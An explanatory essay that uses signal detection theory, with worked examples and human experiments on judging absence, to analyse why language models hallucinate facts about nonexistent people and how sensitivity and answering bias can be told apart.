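# Signal detection theory and LLM hallucination: why models assert information that is absent

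## Signal detection theory and how it maps onto a language model's answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by continuing text. Suppose a user asks one for a short biography of Edvin Tarrow, a fictional Norwegian glaciologist of the 1920s. The model may reply that it has no information about him, or it may say, in the same tone it would use for Marie Curie, that Tarrow came from Bergen, studied in Kristiania and mapped the Jostedal glacier. Such a biography is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

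A model could invent an answer about Tarrow for two reasons. Nothing inside it may distinguish Tarrow from a real glaciologist, or something may, but the model answers anyway because it requires very little evidence. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and human perception in the 1950s, is the standard tool for telling these faults apart. According to Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, it applies whenever a judgement has to rest on noisy, imperfect evidence. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, apply it to hallucination. A model either answers a question or abstains, and it can go wrong through poor discrimination or too low a threshold for answering. The narrower hypothesis at issue here is that models assert what is absent because absence, unlike presence, leaves no evidence of its own, and because training gives them little reason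 to report that they found nothing. The question is whether absence is really harder for a model to detect or the model just answers too readily.

### How a model comes to answer or abstain

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with next-token prediction. A program splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The result is a base model, which writes by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities and appending it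 to the text. When a base model is given the words "Edvin Tarrow grew up in", it has to spread its probability over some continuation, and Norwegian towns are good candidates whether or not Tarrow existed.

A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. They usually train it on example conversations, again by next-token prediction, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a program that checks the result. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward or penalize a whole reply, including "I don't know", whereas next-token prediction trains the model to predict those words like any other text.

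Abstention means answering "I don't know" or "it is not there" instead of giving a specific answer. It differs from declining a harmful request, where the model may well have the answer. A model has no separate channel for abstaining, so the words of an abstention compete for probability with the names of towns. Experimenters have to decide which replies count as abstentions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counted a reply only if it began with the word "abstain", while *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, relies on a judge's label. A reply that Tarrow "seems to have been a minor Norwegian scientist, though details are scarce" falls between asserting and abstaining, so the scoring rule determines how it is recorded.

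### Four outcomes and two numbers

Suppose the signal to detect is a real person about whom there is something to say. A question about a real person is a signal trial, and a question about an invented one is a noise trial. Two kinds of trial and two kinds of reply give four outcomes.

| | Model gives a biography | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Real person (signal trial) | Hit | Miss |
| Invented person (noise trial) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

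The hit rate H is the share of signal trials in which the model gives a biography, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of noise trials in which it does. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA, so H and FA together describe the whole table. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, show why both are needed in studies of vigilance, where people watch for rare targets over long periods. People can detect fewer targets over time because they become more reluctant to report them, but researchers have mostly tracked the detection rate and interpreted its decline as a loss of sensitivity.

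The theory explains the four outcomes by assuming that every trial yields some amount of evidence on a single scale. For a person in a memory experiment, the evidence might be how familiar a word feels; for a model, it might be an internal quantity that tends to be higher for names common in its training text. Signal trials yield more evidence on average than noise trials, but both vary, and their bell-shaped distributions overlap. For example, some invented names resemble famous ones, and some real people rarely appear in the training text. The observer sets a criterion on the scale and says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. H is the proportion of the signal distribution above the criterion, and FA is the proportion of the noise distribution above it.

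Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion measure c is the distance from the point midway between the means to the place where the observer actually draws the line. For distributions that are normal and equally wide, both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell signal from noise. A negative c means that the observer is liberal, or says "present" readily, and a positive c means that the observer is conservative. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors drop the minus sign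 from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of a positive or negative value.

Suppose we ask a model about 100 real people and 100 fictional ones, and it writes biographies for 90 of the real people and 40 of the fictional ones. Then z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ ≈ 1.53 and c ≈ −0.51. The model separates the two groups moderately well and leans toward answering. With the same evidence but a neutral criterion, c = 0, it would answer about 78% of the questions on real people and 22% of those on fictional ones. Hallucinated biographies would fall by almost half, but the model would also write about 12 fewer biographies of real people.

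The change only raises proportion correct from 75% to 78%. Stanislaw and Todorov list proportion correct among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias, along with the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the difference between those two rates. One of their examples is hypnosis, which sometimes improves recall but also brings more false memories. We need separate estimates of d′ and c to tell whether hypnosis improves memory or makes people report memories they are unsure of. The same holds for a new version of a chatbot that gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

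d′ cannot be computed when a hit or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens, for example, when a model answers every question about a real person. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101, or 0.995. The corrected d′ depends partly on the number of trials. The correction also cannot recover information the test didn't collect, and an observer who gives the same answer to everything provides very little.

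### The ROC curve and unequal variance

Each position of the criterion gives one pair of rates, and plotting H against FA as the criterion moves from strict to lax traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An observer who cannot tell signal from noise has a curve that lies on the diagonal, where H equals FA. The better the observer discriminates, the more the curve bows toward the upper left corner. The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of the criterion. It equals the proportion of correct choices the observer would make if shown one signal and one noise item together and asked to pick the signal. For the imaginary model, that proportion is about 86%, assuming equal spreads. An experimenter can draw the curve from confidence ratings instead of repeatedly asking the observer to change its criterion, because each step on the rating scale acts as a criterion.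 For a language model, the probability of its answer can replace the rating.

The signal and noise distributions may not have equal spreads. Evidence could easily vary more for real people, who range from world-famous to barely recorded, than for invented people, about whom there is no record. If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. A slope below 1 therefore suggests that the evidence varies more on signal trials.

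When the variances are unequal, d′ also changes with the position of the line. For example, the noise might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.25. With the line at 0.25, H = 0.84, FA = 0.40 and d′ = 1.25. With the line at 1.5, H = 0.50, FA = 0.07 and d′ = 1.5. The more cautious observer appears more sensitive, although the evidence is the same. Researchers then prefer the area under the ROC curve or d_a, a variant of d′ that divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a single pair of rates cannot show whether these measures are needed; that requires ratings. Even a slope below 1 does not prove that the variances are unequal. Rabe, Lindsay and Kliegl (2021), in *ROC Asymmetry Is Not Diagnostic of Unequal Residual Variance*, prove that equal-variance observers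 whose c and d′ vary systematically can also produce an asymmetric curve.

### Where the criterion ought to sit

A liberal criterion sounds like a defect. Whether it is one depends on how often signals occur and on what each outcome is worth. Measure the evidence x from the midpoint between two distributions of equal variance. The signal distribution is then higher than the noise distribution at x by a factor of e^(x·d′). The observer should say "present" when this factor exceeds a threshold β, which combines the odds against a signal with the payoffs:

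β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)]

Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) set out this result in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* and stress that a criterion can be optimal only for a stated goal, such as accuracy or reward. An observer who maximises one may do badly on the other.

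Suppose that d′ is 1.5, that 90% of the people users ask about are real, and that all right decisions are equally good and all wrong ones equally bad. Then β = 1/9 and the best c is about −1.46. With that criterion, the model answers nearly 99% of the questions about real people, but it also invents answers to 76% of those about fictional people. This is still the most accurate policy available to it, with the right decision on 91% of all trials, against 77% for a model with a neutral criterion. If half the names in a test were fictional, the same model's accuracy would drop to 61%, while the neutral model's would stay at 77%. The lower score would reflect the difference between the base rates in the test and in normal use more than a fault in the model.

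Poor discrimination makes false alarms more rational because d′ is in the denominator of the formula for the best criterion. When 90% of the names are real and d′ is 3, the best criterion produces false alarms on about 22% of noise trials. When d′ is 0.5, it produces them on nearly all noise trials, because such weak evidence can almost never outweigh nine-to-one odds.

A large penalty for false alarms can offset a high base rate of real names. Suppose a hit earns one point, a false alarm loses nine, and an abstention scores zero whether or not the name is real. The ninefold penalty cancels the nine-to-one odds that a name is real, so β returns to 1 and the neutral criterion is best. If a false alarm carries no penalty, β is zero and the best policy is always to answer. In the research that Stanislaw and Todorov review, jurors likewise need less evidence to convict when the sentence is light.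 Which criterion is rational therefore depends on the payoffs chosen, and a person about whom a chatbot invents a criminal record would be unlikely to choose equal payoffs.

### Why false alarms alone do not show that absence is harder

The imaginary model makes errors on 40% of the fictional people and only 10% of the real ones because of where its criterion sits, not because absence is harder to detect than presence. If the criterion moves from −0.51 to +0.51 and the evidence stays the same, the error rates swap, so the model misses 40% of the real people and gives answers for 10% of the fictional ones. The equal-variance model has no separate sensitivity to absence, because d′ measures the distance between the two distributions.

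Models with the same 40% false-alarm rate can also differ considerably in how well they tell real people from fictional ones. A second model that answers for about 60% of real people and 40% of fictional ones has d′ ≈ 0.51 and no bias. A test with only fictional names would not distinguish the two models, even though the first has three times the d′ and more bias.

This mistake is easy to make when a test contains only noise trials. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a test that asks 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions about common misconceptions, without supplying evidence for any of them. Every reply other than an abstention counts as a hallucination. The paper rightly describes this as a measure of abstention and not of factual accuracy, because a program that always printed "abstain" would score perfectly. To support the claim that absence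 is harder, an experiment also needs signal trials and more evidence than a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, such as the shape of the ROC curve or a comparison of how well confidence tracks accuracy after "present" and after "absent" answers. Research on people's judgements of absence uses both kinds of evidence.

### Four things the signal can be

So far the signal has been a real person, but it could instead be a fact about that person stored in the model's parameters. An experimenter can check whether a person exists, but usually has to guess whether the model has stored any facts about them. Suppose the training text contained nothing useful about 20 of the 100 real people. The model answered about 90 of the 100, so it answered for at least 10 of those 20. Those answers were counted as hits, but they are false alarms if the signal is a stored fact.

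Research on language models has used the word "signal", or could use it, for at least four different things.

| What the signal is | Signal trial | Noise trial | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact stored in the model | A question on something the model learned | A question on something it never learned | A specific answer with no stored fact behind it |
| An item in the prompt or image | A photograph with a dog in it | A similar photograph without one | Reporting a dog |
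| The correctness of an answer already produced | The answer is right | The answer is wrong | Endorsing the wrong answer |
| An omission | A text that lacks a line | The complete text | Reporting a gap where there is none |

When the item would be in the prompt, as with a photograph, the model has all the relevant material and could in principle search it and find that the item is missing. It cannot search the facts in its parameters this way. To recognize that a person is not real, it would need something like a self-model, with some knowledge of what it would have remembered if the person were real. Because of this difference, a failure on stored facts does not predict a failure on photographs, or the reverse.

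Maniscalco and colleagues distinguish judgements about the world from judgements about whether one's own decision was right. An experimenter can set the share of signal trials for the first kind, but for the second kind that share is the observer's accuracy. For example, any specific biography of Edvin Tarrow is wrong, so once the model has written one, judging that answer is always a noise trial. Writing the biography is a false alarm, but the model might then rate it as very doubtful, which would be a correct rejection of its own answer.

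When a model has to detect omissions, the sign of the criterion reverses because the signal is now an absence. A model that overlooks a deleted line commits a miss, and a tendency to treat everything as present appears as a conservative criterion. The same reversal occurs when researchers define abstention as the response. *AgentAbstain* treats tasks on which an agent should hold back as the signal, so a positive c means a bias toward acting, whereas *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats warranted action as the signal, so a positive c means reluctance to act. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged, flips the sign of c, and replaces the slope of the z-transformed ROC curve with its reciprocal. Anyone who compared the two papers' criteria without noticing the different labels would get the direction of the bias backwards.

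Even within one mapping, a criterion estimated in one setting may not apply in another. Dong and colleagues observe that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, so different benchmarks share no zero point. The estimate also reflects any preference for a particular word. A model that favours "No" looks conservative when "No" means abstaining and liberal when the wording is reversed. To avoid the first problem, they use a rule to compute the strength of the evidence, based on whether a tool such as a humidifier would bring a room closer to its proper state. To address the second, they ask each question with both wordings.

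### An observer that writes its own stimulus

In a hearing test, the tone is the same however willing the listener is to report hearing it, but there is no such fixed stimulus when a language model answers in its own words. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) treated the correctness of the model's answer as the signal and the average log-probability of its tokens as the evidence. He tried to move the criterion by changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the model draws each token. In a human experiment, changing the payoffs should shift the criterion (c) and leave sensitivity (d′) unchanged. Changing the temperature shifted both the criterion and the measured sensitivity. It also changes which answer the model writes, so the items being judged change too. Cacioli therefore treats the mapping as a way to measure performance, not as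 a theory of how the model works internally.

Free writing also affects the noise distribution by selecting for wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability. Cacioli found that these answers often had higher average probability than the correct answers as the dataset worded them, while wrong answers picked at random scored far lower. This selection may explain part of what looks like weak discrimination.

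Whether sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are independent in a model has to be tested. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Changing the stated share of AI-written texts mainly shifted the criterion, but sensitivity was not strictly constant. The two measures are close enough to independent to be useful, though a small difference in d′ between two prompts is somewhat suspect.

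A biography also fits this framework poorly because it makes many claims instead of giving a single "yes". A model can answer a question about a real glaciologist, which scores as a hit, and still get the birthplace, the dates and the glacier wrong. Each of those errors is a hallucination by the definition above, but the table of four outcomes has no cell for them unless the experimenter scores every statement separately. The model also doesn't decide whether to answer just once. It produces one token at a time, and each token conditions the next, so an opening such as "Edvin Tarrow was a Norwegian" may make abstention much less probable.

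An experimenter can restore a fixed stimulus by asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Was there a Norwegian glaciologist called Edvin Tarrow?" Each answer is then clearly a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection. But the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a model that answers "no" to that question may still write a biography of Tarrow when a user asks for one.

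## What experiments on people show about judging absence, and the hypothesis drawn from them

The idea that absence is harder to judge than presence comes from research on human perception and memory. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) brings together several lines of this research. Mazor claims that a person can judge something absent only if they know they would have noticed it had it been there.

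The example is a shopper looking for a carton of oat milk and a durian, a tropical fruit with a very strong smell. Finding the oat milk takes no reflection, because the shopper sees the carton. With the durian, the shopper has only a lack of smell to go on, and a blocked nose would produce the same experience. So the shopper sniffs a mandarin. It smells normal, which shows only that the shopper's nose works, but the shopper becomes more confident that the shop has no durians, even though a mandarin carries no information about the shop's stock of them.

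If the shopper smells nothing, the chance that a durian is nearby depends on how reliably the shopper can smell one. Suppose half of all such shops stock durians and the shopper never imagines the smell. If the shopper can smell 95% of nearby durians, smelling nothing leaves about a 5% chance that there is one. If the shopper can smell only half of them, the chance is 33%.

Mazor calls this kind of knowledge a mental self-model, a simplified internal description of one's own perception, attention and memory. People use it to predict what they would perceive in situations that have not occurred, and they often cannot put it into words. Someone who says there is no glass of water on the desk will probably explain that they can see it isn't there. According to Mazor, they fail to see a glass and believe they would have seen one if it were there.

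### Two ways of knowing whether

Mazor takes this logic from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, who gave two definitions of what it means for John to know whether a statement P is true.

- Symmetrical: if P is true, John knows that it is true, and if P is false, John knows that it is false.
- Dissymmetrical: if P is true, John knows that it is true, and John knows that he would know.

The symmetrical definition suits a statement such as "It is not yet 3 pm", because a clock can confirm or refute it. The dissymmetrical definition suits "I have met this person before". A memory of the meeting would confirm the statement, but people do not store memories of meetings that never took place, so someone can reject it only by reasoning that they would have remembered such a face.

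A language model has the same problem when a user asks about Edvin Tarrow, the invented glaciologist. Writers sometimes record that a person or thing never existed, as when an encyclopedia explains that a supposed explorer was a hoax, but nobody has written this about Tarrow.

On this account, the more precisely a person knows what evidence to expect, the easier it is to notice that the evidence is missing. A shopper who knows which shelf durians go on can be surer that the store has none, and anyone who knows the alphabet will quickly notice a missing J between I and K.

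### From a guessing parameter to a wider distribution

Blackwell's high-threshold model of 1952 builds the dissymmetrical definition into a theory of vision. When a target is present, the observer detects it with probability d (a plain probability here, unlike d′) and says "yes". An observer who detects nothing still says "yes" with probability g, a rate of guessing that the observer controls. When the target is absent there is nothing to detect, so every answer is a guess:

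H = d + (1 − d)g

FA = g

When the target is absent, the probability of answering "no" depends only on g. Better eyesight raises d, and therefore the hit rate, but doesn't by itself change the correct-rejection rate, 1 − g. That rate rises only if observers know their eyesight is good enough to treat seeing nothing as evidence of absence, and therefore lower g.

Suppose nine in ten questions are about real people, all errors are equally bad, and a model recognizes a real person's name with probability d. If d is 0.8, an unrecognized name still has a 0.64 probability of belonging to a real person, so the model should answer. If d is 0.95, that probability is 0.31 and the model should abstain. The better policy changes at d ≈ 0.89. Without an estimate of its own d, a model could not determine which policy is right.

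Researchers have mostly abandoned the high-threshold model because perception turned out to be graded, even for stimuli below the threshold. The unequal-variance version of signal detection theory keeps a milder form of the asymmetry. In the earlier example, noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and signal has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. If the line is halfway between the means, at 0.75, the evidence lands 2.5 or more above it on 8% of signal trials, but 2.5 or more below it on only 4% of noise trials. If confidence grows with distance from the line, the observer will be very sure of presence nearly twice as often as of absence.

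In this version, absence leaves some evidence, because a very low value on the scale counts against presence. But very low values are rarer than very high ones.

Mazor also points out that in both models the correct-rejection rate depends only on what the observer controls (g or the position of the line), while the hit rate also depends on sensitivity. In signal detection theory this is partly a matter of convention, because it also holds for equal variances if we measure the line from the mean of the noise. The unequal variances make absence different from presence, and an experiment can look for them.

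### Detecting a faint target

The most direct evidence comes from tasks with a target so faint that people often miss it. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, ran one such task online. A patch of visual noise, which sometimes contained a faint striped pattern, appeared for 50 milliseconds before a second image masked it. The 105 participants reported whether they had seen the pattern and rated their confidence by resizing a circle. They were right 76% of the time.

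On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was 0.20 higher for "present" answers than for "absent" answers, and "present" answers came 124 milliseconds sooner. Confidence also predicted accuracy less well for "absent" answers. A randomly chosen correct "present" answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for "absent" answers and 50% expected by chance. This gap was larger than an equal-variance observer with the same sensitivity and bias would produce. The median z-ROC slope was 0.86, which suggests that the signal distribution is wider than the noise distribution.

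The researchers added this experiment late, to check that their method could detect the usual asymmetry. In a registered report, researchers commit to their predictions and analyses before they collect the data. The six experiments they had registered tested the broader idea that people treat absence in general as a default, which they give up only when evidence contradicts it. If so, the asymmetry should also appear when two shapes differ by one feature, or when one of them violates an expectation. At least 106 people took part in each experiment, telling apart Q and O, C and O, tilted and vertical lines, curved and straight lines, cubes seen from two angles, or normal and mirror-reversed Ns.

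In the first four pairs, participants were more confident when they reported the shape with the extra feature. None of the six pairs showed the predicted difference in how well confidence tracked accuracy, once the analysis allowed for response bias. With C and O the difference was reversed, and with the Ns people were faster and more confident about the ordinary letter. Mazor and colleagues concluded that the results count against default reasoning as the cause and suggest an origin in low-level vision. That makes it harder to extend the asymmetry to language models, because they lack low-level vision and the extension requires the asymmetry to hold for absence in general.

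They also note that models with unequal variances fit detection data very well without assuming that judging absence is a different kind of process. The shape of the ROC curve therefore can't show that people consult a self-model. An experiment can show that only by changing what people know about their own perception.

### When people can monitor their own attention

People can miss a target because the image is poor or because their attention is elsewhere, and they may be able to notice a lapse of attention. Kanai, Walsh and Tseng tested this in 2010 with six ways of making a target hard to see. With low contrast, masking or flash suppression (a flashing image in one eye hides what the other eye sees), people's confidence did not differ between missed targets and real absences. It did differ when the difficulty came from a second task, from uncertainty about where the target would appear,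 or from the attentional blink, a brief period after one target in which people often fail to see another.

*An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues, 2020) compared the attentional blink with image degradation in the same people. Thirty-five students watched rapid streams of pictures and looked for animals in the two tinted blue. On some trials, the second blue picture came 250 milliseconds after the first, during the blink. On others, it came after 850 milliseconds, but the researchers had scrambled it enough to make it equally difficult. Accuracy was about 70% in both conditions. The average z-ROC slope was 0.87 for scrambled pictures and 1.11 for the blink, so the usual asymmetry reversed in the blink. Confidence after "no" also separated right from wrong answers better in the blink, although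 participants were less confident in their "no" answers overall.

Mazor explains the reversal with a simulation. On empty trials, the strength of what the observer perceives has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On target trials it has mean 3 + ε, where ε varies from trial to trial with standard deviation 1. An observer who cannot sense ε must keep the line fixed, say at 1.5. Measured from that line, the evidence has variance 2 on target trials (1 from ordinary noise and 1 from ε) and variance 1 on empty trials, so the z-ROC slope is about 0.71.

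An observer who can sense ε, perhaps by noticing that their attention has drifted, can move the line to (3 + ε)/2 on every trial. The average evidence is then (3 + ε)/2 above the line when the target is there and the same distance below it when it isn't. Both variances are 1.25, so the asymmetry disappears. If the observer overestimates the effect of attention and moves the line too far, the evidence becomes more variable on empty trials than on target trials, which gives a slope above 1 like the one in the blink. All three cases have the same stimuli and senses, and differ only in the observer's knowledge of their own state.

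The data do not establish this explanation. Kellij and colleagues found that the unequal-variance model fitted clearly better for only 17 of the 35 participants with scrambled pictures and 12 with the blink. They also warn that, because they built the ROC curves from confidence ratings, an observer with equal variances could produce the same slopes if their confidence were noisier after one of the two answers.

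Mazor, Moran and Press (2024) tested a related prediction in *The role of counterfactual visibility in inference about absence* by covering part of the display. In their model, people judge whether a target is present by how visible it is, and whether it is absent by how visible they believe it would have been if it were there. Participants' behaviour matched the model's key predictions when different amounts of the display were covered.

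### Giving up a search on the first trial

Someone who searches for a red dot among blue dots finds it at once, however many blue dots there are. People are also quick to say that there is no red dot, which is harder to explain because nothing stands out in an all-blue display. They may know in advance that a red dot would catch their eye, or they may have learned from earlier trials how soon they can safely stop looking. Most laboratory studies cannot separate these explanations because a few participants complete hundreds of trials each.

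Mazor and Fleming, in *Efficient search termination without task experience*, did the opposite and gave 1,187 people 12 trials each, after some practice with letters. The target was always a red dot. Each display held four or eight items, and the distractors were either all blue dots or a mixture of blue dots and red squares, which makes the search harder. The first four trials had no target, but the participants weren't told this.

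In those four trials, each additional item added 18 milliseconds to the time people took to answer "absent" in the mixed displays, but only 0.15 milliseconds in the all-blue ones. The difference was already present on the first trial, before anyone had seen a red dot or received any feedback on this search.

A second experiment with 887 people replaced the blue dots with red squares, so that only shape marked the target. People again gave up more efficiently in these displays than in the mixed ones. Afterwards they ranked the displays by difficulty, and 83 of them wrongly ranked the shape search as harder than the mixed search. Those 83 had still given up more efficiently in the shape search, so they were not guided by a belief they could report.

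Self-knowledge of this kind can also be wrong. A mirror-reversed N stands out among normal Ns, yet when none is there, people check the letters one by one before saying so. Mazor interprets this to mean that their self-model does not include the fact that an unfamiliar letter would have stood out.

### Memories people would have had

The memory experiments are the closest human parallel to a question about Edvin Tarrow, because people have to answer from what they have stored in memory. In a typical study, participants learn a list of words and later sort a mixture of listed and new words into "old" and "new". Words that people recognize well when they are old also tend to be easy to reject when they are new, which psychologists call the mirror effect. Brown, Lewis and Monk found in 1977 that people were especially confident in judging whether their own name had been on a list, both when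 it had been and when it had not. Mazor argues that a good memory for one's own name can explain the confident rejections only if people also know that their memory for it is good.

Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) provide the strongest support because they changed the belief itself. They led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember than uncommon ones, and another group to believe the reverse. In a later recognition test, people who thought common words were more memorable were more likely to call common words new, and the other group showed the opposite pattern. In one experiment, participants formed their own beliefs by doing a memory task. One group did a free recall task, which is easier with common words, and the other did a recognition task, which is easier with uncommon words. In signal detection terms, a belief about memory moved the criterion for a whole class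 of words.

*Subjective Memorability and the Mirror Effect* (Wixted, 1992) offers evidence against this explanation of the mirror effect. People are better at recognizing uncommon words they have studied, and at rejecting uncommon words they haven't, than they are with common words. But when asked to predict which words would be more memorable, they consistently chose the common ones. If they rejected words because of beliefs about memorability, they should have been better at rejecting common words. The mirror effect could instead arise without any self-knowledge, because uncommon words feel less familiar than common ones when they are new and more familiar once they have been studied.

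Very rare words fit neither explanation. In one of Wixted's experiments, 72 students studied 150 words, a third of them so rare that most undergraduates would not know them. When a test trial offered a very rare word and a merely uncommon one, neither of which had been on the list, the students picked the very rare word 60% of the time, although it was surely less familiar. Wixted suggests that false alarms may depend on how much a new word overlaps in sound or meaning with words on the list. He also notes that people have little experience of remembering very rare words, so they could badly misjudge how memorable those words are. A language model may be in a similar position with an unknown surname.

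Mazor proposes that people made wrong predictions because they use self-knowledge they cannot report. The 83 searchers with mistaken rankings make this plausible. But if researchers infer the self-model only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, almost any pattern of rejections will fit some self-model. Strack and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the belief first and predicting its effect. Their experiments show that beliefs about memory can affect judgements of absence, but leave open how much of the ordinary mirror effect comes from such beliefs.

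### Accounts that need no self-model

Some philosophers hold that people perceive absence directly. Anna Farennikova describes returning to a café table and seeing at once that her laptop is gone. She explains this as a mismatch between what she expected to see and what she saw. Mazor responds with a variation in which a waiter is standing in front of the table. Farennikova again doesn't see what she expected, but she would not conclude that the laptop is gone, because she knows she couldn't see it even if it were there. She could reply that her expectation changes when something blocks the view, but Mazor argues that adjusting it this way already requires a model of one's own perception.

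A similar rival explanation for visual search is that people may take in the whole display at once and see that everything in it is blue. Mazor and Fleming respond that the visual system could only register "all blue" if it represented, at least implicitly, that a red item would have changed its response. They allow that this representation could be as simple as a threshold on the activity of some neurons. This defends the theory by requiring very little of a self-model. If a well-placed threshold is enough, a neural network could acquire one through ordinary training, and the claim that language models lack a self-model is much harder to defend.

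Gold and Shadlen proposed a rule that needs no criterion. To decide whether a light is on, the brain could subtract the activity of neurons that respond to darkness from the activity of neurons that respond to light, and answer "on" if the result is positive. Mazor points out that the rule works only when the two groups respond symmetrically, which is unlikely for most objects. Neurons that respond to the absence of cats would have to fire almost all the time, as would neurons for the absence of zebra stripes and everything else that is usually absent.

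This objection is weaker for a language model answering questions about people. A single signal that the model has no information about a name would cover everyone who does not exist, so it would not need a separate signal for each person. Researchers have looked for such entity-recognition signals inside models.

A third possibility is that people learn when to say "absent" from the task itself. Chun and Wolfe found that after missing a target, people take longer to say "absent" on later trials, and a simple rule that adjusts one threshold after each outcome can reproduce this. The first-trial results show that learning during the experiment is not the whole explanation. Participants could still have learned from practice before the experiment, because they had all spent a lifetime looking for things and finding out whether they had missed them. A language model might learn in the same way,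 but only if its training included feedback on its misses and false alarms.

### The hypothesis for language models

Mazor writes about people and does not discuss language models. The hypothesis that connects this work to hallucination takes two premises from Mazor's account and adds two about training and behaviour, from which a conclusion follows:

1. Absence supplies no evidence of its own, so an observer has to infer it from a lack of evidence for presence.
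2. To make that inference well, the observer needs a self-model, which tells it what it would have noticed or remembered had the thing been there.
3. Next-token training gives a language model little of this knowledge and little reason to voice it.
4. When the evidence is unclear, a model's default is to answer.
5. Language models therefore assert information that is absent.

The human evidence supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which evidence for absence exists but is seldom strong. The best support for premise 2 comes from visual search and the experiments on beliefs about memory. The human evidence doesn't bear on premise 3, which depends on what training rewards, or on premise 4. Researchers can test predictions from each part of the hypothesis on models.

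| Part of the hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No evidence from absence | Confidence tracks accuracy less well after "absent" than after "present", and z-ROC slopes are below 1 | No difference once the analysis allows for the criterion |
| 2. Need for a self-model | Models reject invented items best where they would surely know a real one; changing what a model believes about its own knowledge changes its rejections | Rejections depend only on how familiar a name looks |
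| 3. Little help from next-token training | Base models are poor at telling which questions they can answer and rarely say when they can't; rewarding abstention improves matters | Base models already know, and say, what they do not know |
| 4. A default of answering | Models give specific answers when the evidence is weak, even when errors are costly | Models abstain unless something triggers an answer |
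| 5. Assertion of absent information | False answers become rarer when a model gains self-knowledge or adopts a stricter criterion | Neither change makes much difference |

Premise 2 predicts a mirror effect. A model should reject an invented American president more easily than an invented Norwegian glaciologist, because its training text would almost certainly have mentioned a real president. A fair test would have to compare invented names that look equally plausible.

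The premises about absence also imply that a precise expectation will help a model notice what is missing. A model should notice a missing item in a numbered list more easily than a missing line in an unfamiliar poem. AbsenceBench is relevant because models must find what someone has deleted from a text, but they are also given the original, so a failure would support premise 1 more than premise 2.

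Premise 3 combines two claims that a good experiment should separate. If training gives a model no information about the gaps in its knowledge, d′ will be low however an experimenter measures it. If training only fails to give the model an incentive to report those gaps, its internal activity may distinguish real names from invented ones well even though its answers do not.

### Hesitation is not hallucination

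The analogy has a large gap because people hesitate when they judge absence but do not usually claim to have seen things that are not there. In the experiment with the striped pattern, participants were slower and less sure when they said "absent", yet they said "present" on only about 51% of trials.

In some of the registered experiments, participants were biased toward reporting presence, choosing the C, the tilted line or the curved line on about 56% or 57% of trials. The bias was small, and these experiments did not show the predicted asymmetry in how well confidence tracked accuracy, so it gives little reason to think that difficulty with absence makes people assert presence.

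Premise 4 reverses the default that Mazor and colleagues proposed for people, which is to assume absence until something contradicts it. In the high-threshold model, an observer who detects nothing could set g at 0 and never raise a false alarm, or set it at 1 and raise one on every noise trial. The observer lacks evidence from absence in both cases. This lack produces hallucination only when combined with a liberal criterion, which needs its own explanation.

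Two explanations rely only on how models work and what people ask them. First, most of the people users ask about are real, and this high base rate can make answering almost every question the most accurate policy. Second, a model's uncertainty may not show in its text. A person who is unsure can pause or say so. A model completing "Edvin Tarrow was born in" might give ten towns a probability of 9% each and all forms of abstention the remaining 10%. It would then name a town nine times in ten, and the user would not see how low that town's probability was.

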